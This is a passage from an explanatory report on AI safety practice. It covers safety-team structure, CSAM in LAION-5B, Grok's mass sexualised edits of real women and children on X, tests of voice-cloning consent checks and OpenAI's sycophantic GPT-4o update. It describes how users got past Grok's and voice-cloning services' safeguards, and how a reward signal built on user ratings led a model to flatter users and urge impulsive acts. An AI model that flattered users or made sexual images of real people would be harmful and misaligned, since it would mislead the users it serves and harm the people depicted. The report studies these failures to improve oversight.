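| Policy or legal department | Separate from product managers, but close to the company's legal and political interests | Depends on formal rights to see unreleased models | Strong when the law is clear, weaker otherwise |

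Suppose a tester discovers, two weeks before launch, that a new voice assistant will imitate any caller who asks it to. If the tester works in a central team, their manager can take the problem to a senior executive without risking a deadline of their own, and may know how another product's developers fixed the same flaw. But the team may have received the finished model only that week. Ethics staff interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues in 2023 described product teams that withheld test versions and release dates. A central team is also easy to close because it has its own budget line and no product depends on it day to day.

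A tester who works among the assistant's developers might have found the flaw months earlier, when retraining the model was still cheap. Outsiders would never hear about it, because there would be no dispute to report. If the tester finds the flaw two weeks before launch, they must take it to a manager whose main goal is to launch on time. Specialists who work within product teams also tend to work on whatever their team is building. When Meta's responsible AI staff joined the generative AI group, they gave more attention to chatbots and presumably less to older systems.

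In a policy or legal department, the tester can ask a lawyer whether imitating callers breaks the law. This can be the most powerful position, because product teams gave legal arguments the most weight in the interviews by Ahlawat and colleagues. Moving Google's responsibility staff to global affairs might therefore give them more influence over some launches, a possibility they did not mention in their objections. The advantage disappears when the flaw is lawful, for example if the assistant understands some accents badly. A department that lobbies governments also has a reason to keep embarrassing findings out of writing, and studies of whether chatbots harm users' mental health could be very embarrassing.

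Large companies can use all three arrangements at once. Microsoft has an office in its legal department that writes the rules, a central red team, and "champions" in the product groups. It closed its ethics and society team, which was part of that system, but kept the other parts. OpenAI and Meta have relied more on specialists inside research and product groups, so they need another way for staff to take an objection beyond the manager who receives it.

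### Integration or loss of authority

When companies reorganise their safety teams, they usually say that they are building safety into development, while critics usually say that safety staff are losing the authority to disagree. Both can be right, because a specialist who moves into a product team may prevent more problems but be less able to stop a launch.

Microsoft's record best supports the companies' view, since its full-time staff grew and its reviews continued after the ethics and society team closed. The critics' case is strongest at OpenAI in 2024, where the team apparently did not get the resources it had been promised and one of its two leaders complained publicly within days of resigning. Google's 2026 move fits neither account well. It takes the staff away from development, so it is hardly integration, and it may give them more influence with the company's lawyers but less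 with its engineers.

Figures on how often specialists object to launches would be useful, but they could mislead. Suppose specialists objected to 40 launches in the year before a reorganisation, and product managers made changes in 20 cases. The following year they objected to ten and got changes in nine. The company could report that managers now accept 90% of objections, up from 50%, while a critic could report that the number of launches changed had fallen by more than half. Specialists may have objected less because developers had fixed problems earlier, or because the specialists had learned which objections their new manager would welcome.

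Counting serious failures after launch would help to separate these explanations. If the number of launches stayed about the same and serious failures fell, earlier fixes would be the likelier explanation. If failures rose, the specialists probably either no longer saw enough of the products or were no longer willing to complain. Someone other than the product teams would have to do the counting, because those teams could lower the count by looking less carefully.

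Companies could also publish how many days testers have with the final version of a model, who sets the testers' pay, and who can delay a launch against a product manager's wishes. To show whether work on new harms had displaced older work, they would need to report how many full-time staff work on each subject, counting those who test decisions about people separately from those who test generated content.

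The Google move is a fairly good test case because its date and the size of the team are known, and the Wall Street Journal reported what staff feared beforehand. If the staff are right, the unit should get Gemini models later than it did inside DeepMind, and its technical specialists should leave at a higher rate than their colleagues who stayed at DeepMind. Google could show they are wrong by publishing the unit's research on chatbots and mental health even when the results make lobbying harder.

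## Image generators in use: sexual images of real people and children

Staffing records show what companies spent on safety but little about how their products behaved. For image generators, some of the best evidence of that behaviour comes from two failures involving sexual images. In one, a researcher found child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in a dataset that developers had used to train image models. In the other, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, altered photographs to undress the people in them and posted the results publicly.

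### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of more than five billion links to images on the open web, each paired with text. Stability AI funded its development, according to 404 Media, and developers trained the popular image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched the dataset for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). He was then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on online abuse.

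Thiel combined four methods. Two compared digital fingerprints, called hashes, with lists of known abuse images. A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies, while PhotoDNA's perceptual hash also matches resized or slightly altered ones. Thiel looked for unlisted images by running classifiers and by searching for close neighbours, which are pictures that a model represents with similar numbers. Outside organisations then verified the new candidates.

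Researchers who searched the LAION-5B training dataset found many hundreds of known child sexual abuse images and many that had not been identified before. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) puts the total at more than 1,000 and notes that the researchers had examined only part of the dataset, so the true number was probably higher.

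A thousand images in five billion is one in five million. The study proved that the images were in the dataset but could not show how much they contributed to what Stable Diffusion can produce. They also matter because each is a record of a crime against a child. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had such material unless they had taken extraordinary steps to avoid it.

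LAION withdrew the LAION-5B dataset after the study. Its leaders had known before the release that they might collect abuse images, because they had discussed the risk in public chats as early as 2021.

A developer who finds an abuse image before training can report and delete it, but the options after training are much worse. Fortune (2023) reported that the Observatory wanted people who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete them or have an intermediary clean them. It also wanted legitimate websites to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion. Removing a model from a website doesn't delete the copies that people have already downloaded.

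### What eleven companies promised and reported

In April 2024 Thorn, a child-protection organisation that builds detection technology, and All Tech Is Human, a responsible-technology non-profit, launched the Safety by Design commitments. The signatories, which do not include xAI, are Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Invoke, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI.

The commitments, reproduced in Thorn's annual progress report *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), cover a model's development, release and later maintenance. Companies promised to keep CSAM out of their training data, test their models repeatedly for this kind of misuse, host models responsibly and publish their progress.

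Besides removing illegal images from training data, companies promised to address the risk of training image, video and audio generators on both adult pornography and innocent pictures of children. A model can combine things it has learned separately, so one trained on both may be able to produce abuse images without having seen any. OpenAI's removal of sexual images from DALL·E 2's training data in 2022 would have reduced this risk.

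By April 2025, the companies described very different stages of progress on training data:

| Company | What it reported |
|---|---|
| Google | Filters at several stages using hashes and classifiers. In 2025 it found CSAM while preparing data and reported it to the US national clearing house. |
| Meta | Filters research data, except data that people have fully reviewed or that comes from platforms with standard protections |
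| Mistral AI | Removes all nudity and avoids certain websites, but does not disclose how accurate its classifiers are |
| Anthropic | Was still setting up hash matching, and had released no model that produces images, video or audio |
| Metaphysic | Has people review every item, all of it supplied by film studios, and found no CSAM |

Google's discovery shows that filtering was still necessary more than a year after Thiel's study. Meta's exception may be a weak point because it depends partly on what platforms say publicly about their own moderation. Metaphysic reported that its software recognised sexual content with about 95% accuracy but was worse at estimating age. A company has to do both to separate pornography from pictures of children.

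Civitai and Invoke said they had no training data to clean because they did not develop their own models. For Civitai, the models it hosts matter more than training data. The site is a popular place to share image models, and Thiel had singled it out when he called on platforms to stop distributing models that people use to make abuse images.

Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a summary of the first year, reports that companies blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content and removed hundreds of models built to make abuse images. The companies supplied all this information themselves, and Thorn did not audit it. The figures include only what the safeguards caught, so a rise could mean better detection or more abuse.

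Thorn also lists what was still lacking. Ordinary filters for adult content can miss abuse images, some of which are deliberately made to look amateurish. More companies need a plan for harmful combinations. Websites don't consistently check models before hosting them, and search engines still lead people to "nudifiers", which turn ordinary photographs into nudes. Thorn supplies specialist detection software, so it has an interest in recommending such tools, but Metaphysic's trouble with age estimation supports its point.

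Some companies outside the initiative have adopted its language. McDowell (2026) writes in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that the video-generation company Runway's approach closely follows Thorn's principles. But companies that have not signed have not promised Thorn that they will report their progress.

### Why developers can't simply test for CSAM

Red teamers who get a model to produce a child sexual abuse image may have committed a crime, because countries such as the United States and Britain prohibit making or possessing such images. These laws protect children, and a broad exception for research could give offenders an excuse. But the laws also make it legally risky for developers to test how often their own models produce these images.

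Developers can lawfully test parts of the problem. They can switch off image generation and check whether a model refuses a written request. They can also test separately whether it will produce adult nudity and realistic children in ordinary settings, because a model that produces both may be able to combine them. These tests provide useful evidence of risk, but they do not measure how often a model's safeguards would fail.

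In October 2025 Thorn asked lawmakers to allow safe partnerships for red teaming. The following month the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let government-approved developers and child-protection organisations red-team models. Limiting the exception to approved testers should make it harder for offenders to exploit.

These legal limits don't explain a failure to test whether a model will undress adults in photographs, because staff can volunteer clothed photographs of themselves for the test.

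### Grok from August 2025 to June 2026

xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content in August 2025, as TechSpot recounts. In late December it added picture editing to Grok on X, the social network it owned. Anyone could reply to a photograph on X and ask Grok's public account to alter it, and Grok would post the new picture where everyone could see it.

Use of Grok's image generator rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images posted by Grok in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. Many users asked it to undress women and children. One woman whose picture Grok had altered replied that it should be deleted immediately.

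X first responded by warning users that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, including permanent suspension. On 8 January it limited image generation on X to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of images, but subscribers could still make them.

On 14 January, X announced stricter limits. Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, xAI would block the generation of such images from scratch only where they were illegal.

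About a week after the new rule, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private. According to Indicator, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, had already reported that people used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

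In June, WIRED found that Grok was still hosting explicit fake images of well-known women. xAI removed the links WIRED had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). The finding shows that xAI's moderation had missed these images, but not whether Grok would still have generated them in June, since users might have created some earlier.

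### Estimating the number of images

Three groups analysed Grok's output at about the same time, using different definitions:

| | AI Forensics | Conger and colleagues | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images examined | More than 20,000 | 525,000 | Random sample of 20,000 |
| Dates of those images | 25 December to 1 January | 1 to 7 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| What they counted | People in minimal clothing | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
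| Share of images | 53% | At least 41% | 65% |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit that studies online hate and disinformation, produced the most widely quoted figures. It counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in underwear, swimwear or other revealing clothing, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH, with the help of AI, identified 12,995 sexualised images in its sample, 101 of which appeared to show children.

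CCDH then scaled these counts up to the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had made in the 11 days. For children, the calculation is

101 / 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000

Using a more exact total, CCDH estimated that there were 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 that appeared to show children. The estimate for children is based on only 101 pictures, so even if CCDH classified every picture correctly, chance could put the true number anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000.

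Classification is probably the larger source of error. Judging from a picture whether someone is 17 or 19 is hard, and a generated person has no real age to check. CCDH's definition also doesn't depend on consent or on whether the person exists, so the three million must include some pictures that harmed nobody. Some later articles describe the estimate as "at least 23,000" abuse images, but 23,000 is the middle of a range, and a sexualised picture of a child is not necessarily CSAM in law.

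Conger and colleagues separately counted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. They used one AI model to find women and another to judge whether an image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. Their total is lower than CCDH's but compatible with it, because they left out men and children and aimed to be conservative. A separate count is useful because readers might suspect CCDH of bias, since Musk sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

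AI Forensics, a European research organisation, reported that 2% of the images in its collection showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. This is four times CCDH's share for children, but the two figures measure different things. AI Forensics used an AI model to estimate ages, and its count includes 18-year-olds, who are adults.

For comparison, Conger and colleagues mention Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest websites for fake sexual videos of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Making a video took more effort than typing a reply to Grok. Visitors also had to seek out the site, whereas Grok posted its pictures on the social network that the victims and their friends already used.

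### Safeguards that were absent, late or too narrow

Users got past Grok's safeguards by asking in plain words for a common and easily predicted kind of abuse, and Grok generated the images publicly. Any checks xAI had on uploaded photographs and finished pictures did not stop these requests. Other developers had dealt with the risk years earlier. OpenAI, for instance, rejected uploads of realistic faces during the DALL·E 2 preview in 2022, a crude rule that would have prevented most of the damage.

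Spicy Mode made the task harder because a company that sells sexual images can't block them all with one broad filter, as a company that bans them can. It has to distinguish real people from invented ones and adults from children, and it has to know whether a real person agreed, which a photograph can't show. The safest rule for a generator that allows adult content is probably to refuse any sexual edit of an uploaded photograph. X adopted a version of that rule two weeks after the surge began.

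X should also have considered the danger before it added the feature. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found no assessment of Grok in X's three annual risk reports. In one report, X called the spread of CSAM a "low risk item" and judged its own controls adequate. The reports treated protecting minors mainly as keeping them away from unsuitable content, which does not protect a child whose photograph someone else uploads.

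Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. She also mentions lawsuits that accuse xAI, so far without proof, of leaving out standard safeguards and training Grok on CSAM. She thinks xAI removed the safeguards or never built them because it wanted speed, edginess and a higher market value. Spicy Mode fits her view, but a very small team could also have missed the problem without anyone deciding to accept it.

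The January restrictions suggest that xAI could have acted sooner. It took about a week to put the feature behind a paywall and another week to block most requests for bikinis, so the changes can't have been very difficult. The remaining gaps came from the choice of where to apply the rule, though it matters little to a victim whether someone made the picture through Grok's account on X or in its app.

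### Ofcom and the European Commission

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 12 January under the Online Safety Act to find out whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks from illegal content and had protected children from pornography. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases it can ask a court to block a service.

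The investigation covers X but not xAI, which Ofcom decided on 3 February was outside its jurisdiction. Ofcom's case therefore deals with what happened on the social network and leaves out the standalone app, which was also producing sexual images. This gap is similar to the one in X's own restrictions. In February and March, Ofcom researchers tested X and Grok on X with their own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulatory changes.

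On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to concentrate on illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and CSAM. It set aside its assessment of X's duties to protect children from harmful content after X fixed a flaw Ofcom had identified. The flaw, which was not directly related to Grok, sometimes let accounts without age checks see pornography that was supposed to be restricted to adults. Ofcom has made no findings on either part of the case and aims to publish another update before the end of 2026.

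The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act. The case was still undecided on 3 December, when Vergnolle called it a test of whether the EU can enforce its existing rules. One issue is whether a platform may leave a built-in chatbot out of its risk assessment. Vergnolle argues that X must include Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system.

Data-protection authorities have instead investigated X's use of personal data. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes an Irish investigation into whether X had a lawful basis for using people's data and had built in data protection from the start. The British authority opened a similar case. Under this approach, the person in a photograph has rights over how a company uses it, even if she has never had an X account.

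Eleven months after the surge, neither Ofcom nor the Commission had reached a decision. Regulators have to give a company the chance to respond, and a hurried decision might not survive an appeal. But X made its changes in January, before any regulator had ruled, because of publicity and the threat of enforcement.

### The EU ban on nudification tools

The Grok case also led EU lawmakers to agree in May 2026 to add a ban to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The ban began to apply on 2 December. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that companies may not sell a system whose purpose is to create CSAM or sexual or intimate images without consent, or one that lacks reasonable safety measures against creating them. The safety requirement matters more to large developers because it covers general image generators as well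 as apps that advertise undressing.

*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards. Developers previously adopted such measures because they chose to or had promised Thorn that they would, but now they need them to sell the product in the EU. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*).

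The ban may not apply to many of the pictures that caused the outcry. It prohibits realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of sexually explicit activity, made without that person's explicit consent. CCDH's three million images included people in swimwear and underwear, whose intimate parts might be covered. A company could therefore comply with the ban and still let users generate a picture of a colleague in a bikini. Other laws may forbid such pictures, but regulators would have to enforce them.

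Enforcement also depends on national authorities. *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned a week earlier that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement framework. The makers of small nudifying apps may be the hardest to reach, since they can change names and countries more easily than X can.

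### Grok and the rest of the industry

Grok is a poor guide to how often other image generators fail. xAI marketed sexual content, employed very few safety staff and connected its generator to a social network. It also scored lower on transparency than most large developers. The 65% share of sexualised images comes from an 11-day craze on one network and is not an estimate for ChatGPT or Gemini.

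Other image generators are not necessarily safe just because they have had no scandal of this size. Researchers could count Grok's pictures because Grok posted them publicly. Most generators deliver pictures privately, so outsiders cannot draw a random sample of 20,000. For those products, the public has to rely on developers' own tests and on victims who happen to discover a picture.

The wider problem predates xAI. Apps for undressing women in photographs appeared around 2019, and the makers of LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion had no connection with Grok. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh writes that AI-generated sexual images on X go well beyond those made by Grok, and that X blocked attempts by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, to study them.

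The Grok case shows that a voluntary system does not constrain a company that stays out of it. Eleven developers had promised safeguards and public reports by the time xAI launched Spicy Mode, but those promises did not protect the people in the pictures on X.

The case gives little evidence that work on new harms displaced work on fairness, or the reverse. xAI neglected both, as far as its documents show, since Reuel and colleagues found nothing in its release reports on bias or any of their other topics. The signatories have added hash matching, specialist classifiers and reporting to the authorities, none of which a fairness team would have needed for a lending model. It is unclear from their progress reports whether the people doing this work were new employees or had moved from other work.

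## Voice cloning in use: tests of consent checks

Cloned voices often reach their targets in private phone calls, so outsiders cannot sample them as they could the pictures Grok posted on X. Outsiders can still open an account with a cloning service, upload somebody else's voice and see whether the service stops them.

### How a short recording becomes a voice

OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) describes the company's own voice-cloning model. The model trains on recordings paired with transcripts and learns to predict the sounds a speaker would most probably make when reading a given text, across many voices, accents and styles. To clone someone's voice, a user supplies 15 seconds of that person's speech, a transcript of it and the new text. The model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until the result resembles that speaker reading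 the new text. OpenAI doesn't retrain the model for each speaker, so a clip from social media can be enough.

The people harmed by voice cloning are often the person whose voice was copied and the person who hears the copy, and neither needs an account with the cloning company. In *Statement of Justin Brookman*, Brookman (2025) gave a US Senate subcommittee several examples collected by Consumer Reports, the non-profit product-testing organisation where he works. In one, a grandparent in New York went to the bank for $5,000 after a call from a "grandson" who said he had crashed his car. The teller said it was a scam, but the grandparent was sure the voice was the grandson's.

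### What a company can check

Before giving access, a company can ask users who they are and what they want the voice for. It can also require the speaker to record a statement of consent, and use speaker recognition to confirm that the statement and the voice sample come from the same person. This comparison is meant to catch a fraudster who reads the statement in their own voice and then uploads a sample of someone else's. But the fraudster could use another company's cloning tool to generate the statement in the other person's voice, and the two recordings might match.

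Some companies also keep a list of well-known voices and refuse to make a clone that sounds too much like one of them. Such a list may protect a president but won't protect the grandson in New York, because the company has no reason to include his voice.

Other measures work after someone has cloned a voice. Software can block phrases common in scams, a watermark can show that a recording is synthetic, and payment details can help investigators find the customer who made it.

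### Three decisions about release

Microsoft restricted its voice-cloning service, Custom Neural Voice, from the start. VentureBeat's *Microsoft launches Custom Neural Voice in limited access* reports that the company reviewed each proposed use and made customers agree to a code of conduct. The voice actor had to record a statement acknowledging that the customer was having a synthetic voice made. Microsoft's *Are you talking to me?* says the company compared this statement with the training recordings before the customer could begin. Its documentation, *Limited Access*, says only that the company reserves the right to make the comparison.

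The code of conduct also prohibited imitating politicians or government officials "even with their consent", according to iStart's *Digital speech gets neural overhaul*. This rule protects listeners, since a clone that the politician approved can still mislead voters.

In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared, Microsoft tightened access further to comply with its revised Responsible AI Standard. Existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to register their intended use and get Microsoft's approval. Speech Technology's *Microsoft Reins in Its Voice Capabilities* quotes Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, saying it was "easy to imagine" people using the technology to impersonate speakers and deceive listeners. *Microsoft Restricts Custom Voice and Facial Recognition AI Access* adds that the same changes restricted face recognition and ended public sales of tools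 that guessed people's emotions, gender and age. Microsoft therefore used the same rules to address an older concern about judging people and a newer one about imitating them.

OpenAI developed its cloning model, Voice Engine, in late 2022, but at first used it publicly only for preset voices recorded with actors. In March 2024 it announced that a small group of partners had been testing custom voices and that it would not yet release the feature widely. According to OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), partners needed the speaker's explicit consent, had to tell listeners that the voice was synthetic, and could not let their own users create voices. OpenAI also said that any wide release should include a check that the speaker had knowingly taken part and a list of blocked voices.

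Consent checks can be hard to design because a rule that every speaker must read out a statement could exclude some of the patients who would benefit most from voice cloning. Doctors at Lifespan, an American health system and one of the partners, used Voice Engine to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech because of a brain tumour. They took the sample from a video made for a school project.

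OpenAI now offers cloning from recordings, but only to customers it considers eligible. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the speaker must read a consent sentence, and the system rejects a sample in a different voice. Because the sentence is fixed and public, a fraudster could prepare a fake recording of it in advance, though they would still need approval from OpenAI's sales team.

ElevenLabs, a synthetic speech company, chose to let anyone clone a voice, which cost $5 in early 2025. Open access suits a small audiobook publisher that would never get through a large company's approval process, but it also means that no employee has to ask what the voice is for. Microsoft and OpenAI lose relatively little business by restricting access because they have many other products, while a company that sells only voices would lose a much larger share.

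### The robocall imitating President Biden

In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received an automated call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's presidential primary. The clone's maker used ElevenLabs technology and said the job cost $150, according to GZERO Media's *That robot sounds just like you*.

Investigators had to find both the software and the people responsible. Pindrop, a company that analyses voices to detect fraud, publicly identified the speech software on 25 January, within days of the first news reports. That narrowed the search to one company's customers but did not show which one was responsible. In February a magician from New Orleans told NBC News that a Democratic operative had paid him to make the recording. NBC Miami reports that the political consultant behind the calls also admitted his part. The public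 learned who was responsible partly because the people involved talked to reporters, which a criminal gang abroad is unlikely to do.

The US Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone services, fined the consultant $6 million. It also made clear that robocalls with AI-generated voices were illegal. New Hampshire's legislature passed a bill requiring political advertisements to disclose their use of AI. These measures applied to callers and advertisers, and none required voice-cloning companies to check for consent.

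By March 2025 ElevenLabs said it blocked the voices of hundreds of public figures. It is unclear how well the block works. In an April 2026 letter, Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire asked the company how many attempts to clone a blocked voice it had detected, how many had succeeded, and how users had got around the system. She also asked how many people it had banned for scams and how it kept them from coming back (Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

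### Consumer Reports' test of six products

Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* reported the best-known test of consent checks in March 2025. The organisation chose six free or cheap products with differing safeguards and tried to clone an employee's voice from publicly available recordings. Its researchers also read the companies' privacy policies and sent them questions, but not every company replied, according to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*.

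| Product | Proof of consent | Price of a clone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Ticking a box | $5 | Cloned easily |
| Speechify | Ticking a box | Free | Cloned easily |
| PlayHT | Ticking a box | Free | Cloned easily |
| Lovo | Ticking a box | Free | Cloned easily |
| Resemble AI | Recording live speech | $1 | Fooled by a recording played from a computer |
| Descript | Recording a specific consent statement | Free | Hard to pass without the speaker or another cloning tool |

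Brookman says four of the six voice-cloning products had no technical check for consent, while NBC Miami says five had safeguards that users could easily bypass. The counts differ because Resemble AI had a check, but users could get past it by playing audio through a loudspeaker. Only Descript required proof of consent that was difficult to fake.

A product that did well on consent checks could still make it hard to trace people who misused it. Descript, like Speechify, Lovo and PlayHT, asked new customers only for a name, an email address or both, so it would have had little information to identify anyone who defeated its consent check. ElevenLabs accepted a false declaration of consent but took a payment, which leaves a record. Consumer Reports recommended that companies collect card details as well as verify consent.

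Resemble AI told NBC News that it had "robust safeguards" against impersonation. Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* reports that ElevenLabs pointed to customer screening, a "voice CAPTCHA", its blocked voices and signed metadata. ElevenLabs may use all of these somewhere, but none of them stopped Consumer Reports from cloning its employee's voice. Blocking public figures' voices would not have helped, and signed metadata is useful only after the clone exists.

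Consumer Reports picked the six products partly for their variety, so the result does not mean that two thirds of all cloning services lack a real check. Proof, an investigative news outlet, had examined eight services in 2024 and also found that most made little or no attempt to confirm consent.

### Speechify again in 2026

In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, worked with law students from UCLA to retest Speechify, one of the six products. The federation's *Draft Complaint* (2026), addressed to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general, reports that Speechify now showed users a script to read aloud before cloning a voice, but did not check what they said. Users could also skip the script by uploading an audio file, and then only had to tick the same kind of box as in 2025.

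The testers easily cloned the voices of a private individual and a public figure. Voices from Speechify, a popular product, also read out well-known scams, including a false tax demand and a tearful plea to a grandmother for $5,000 in bail. More than two years after the 2024 robocall that imitated President Biden, the testers used Speechify to clone his voice from a speech and had the clone deliver the robocall's message.

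These allegations come from a group that wants regulators to act against Speechify, but anyone with an account can repeat the steps. The allegations don't show whether the other five products have improved. Speechify's own staff could have found the problem with the script in minutes if someone had been assigned to look for it. Such testers may be scarce, since few of the red teamers Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed worked on audio.

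### Why the tests can't measure fraud

These tests show whether a product has a consent check and whether a false declaration or a simple trick will satisfy it, but not how much fraud the product enables. Suppose customers of a service with only a tick box make 10,000 clones a month and use 1% of them for fraud, while customers of a service with a much better check make a million a month and use 0.05%. The second service would do better in the tests, but its customers would use 500 clones a month for fraud, compared with 100 at the first.

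A good consent check can also send fraudsters to other tools. Someone whom Descript turned away in 2025 could have paid ElevenLabs $5 or used open-source software, where no company checks for consent. Descript's check would still have protected people from casual misuse by someone such as a schoolmate or an angry colleague, who might not bother to look for another tool.

Official fraud figures don't show which products scammers used either. Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impostor scams in 2025, according to FTC data cited in the complaint, but many of those scams involved no synthetic voice. The FBI's figure for AI-related scams that year is $893 million, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026). That is about 4% of the $21 billion that Americans reported losing to all online scams, a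 total given in the Consumer Federation of America's *Testimony of Ben Winters Before U.S. Senate Committee on Aging Hearing* (2026).

The $893 million includes scams that used AI in other ways, such as fake video. It probably also misses many cloned voices, because victims who believed the call have no reason to mention AI when they report it. It may also include calls that used no cloned voice. Criminals were pretending to be grandchildren in trouble long before voice cloning, and a frightened grandparent may mistake a stranger's young, crying voice for their grandchild's. NBC Miami notes that there is little research on how often audio scams use AI.

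The companies have better evidence. Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and VEED. She asked ElevenLabs how many attempts to clone a voice without consent it had caught before the clone was made, and how many it had caught only afterwards. If every company gave these figures, along with the number of clones it had made, outsiders could start to compare the products.

### Legal duties in the United States

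Consumer Reports' *Petition to the FTC and state Attorneys General* (2025) urged the FTC to finalise a rule against impersonating individuals and to hold companies responsible when they knowingly facilitate fraud. Consumer Reports later delivered a petition signed by more than 75,000 people to the FTC. By April 2026, several bills on deepfakes and impersonation were before Congress, according to Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny*.

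The complaint against Speechify relies mainly on the Federal Trade Commission Act's ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. An unfair practice must cause substantial harm that people cannot reasonably avoid and that outweighs the benefits. The requirement that people cannot reasonably avoid the harm fits voice cloning well, because someone who has never heard of Speechify cannot stop a customer from uploading their voice. The complaint also cites newer state laws, including Tennessee's ELVIS Act and digital forgery statutes in Pennsylvania and Washington.

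Speechify could try to rely on Section 230, the US law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. The complaint argues that the protection does not apply because Speechify generates the audio itself rather than merely hosting it.

The complaint calls the script deceptive as well, since users may assume that Speechify checks what they read. If regulators agreed, a company could be worse off with a fake check than with none, and might remove the check. The unfairness claim would discourage that, because it applies equally to a company that never asks for consent.

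## Chatbots in use: minors and people in distress

A chatbot's effect on a lonely teenager may take months to appear, whereas a tester can find out in minutes whether a voice-cloning product accepts a false declaration of consent. Each of the chatbot's replies could also look acceptable on its own. OpenAI's records show most clearly how tests of single answers missed harm that develops over time.

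### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it agree with users too readily. Researchers call this sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

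The error arose in post-training, when OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its main one. In a hypothetical example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. The honest answer has the higher combined score if the main signal has 80% of the weight (0.72 against 0.58), but the lower one if the two signals have equal weight (0.60 against 0.70). OpenAI believes that several changes that had each looked beneficial together weakened the main signal in this way.

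The company had checked the update before release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by staff experts | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Safety tests that could block a release | Mostly covered harm by malicious users |
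| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI trusted the user trial over its experts' doubts, and later said this was "the wrong call". Such a trial measures whether people like the answers, and someone with a delusion may prefer answers that agree with it. OpenAI also had researchers studying emotional reliance, but had not made their work part of the release process.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, its written rules for how models should behave, had a section against sycophancy. However, OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It promised to let such behaviour block future launches, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement.

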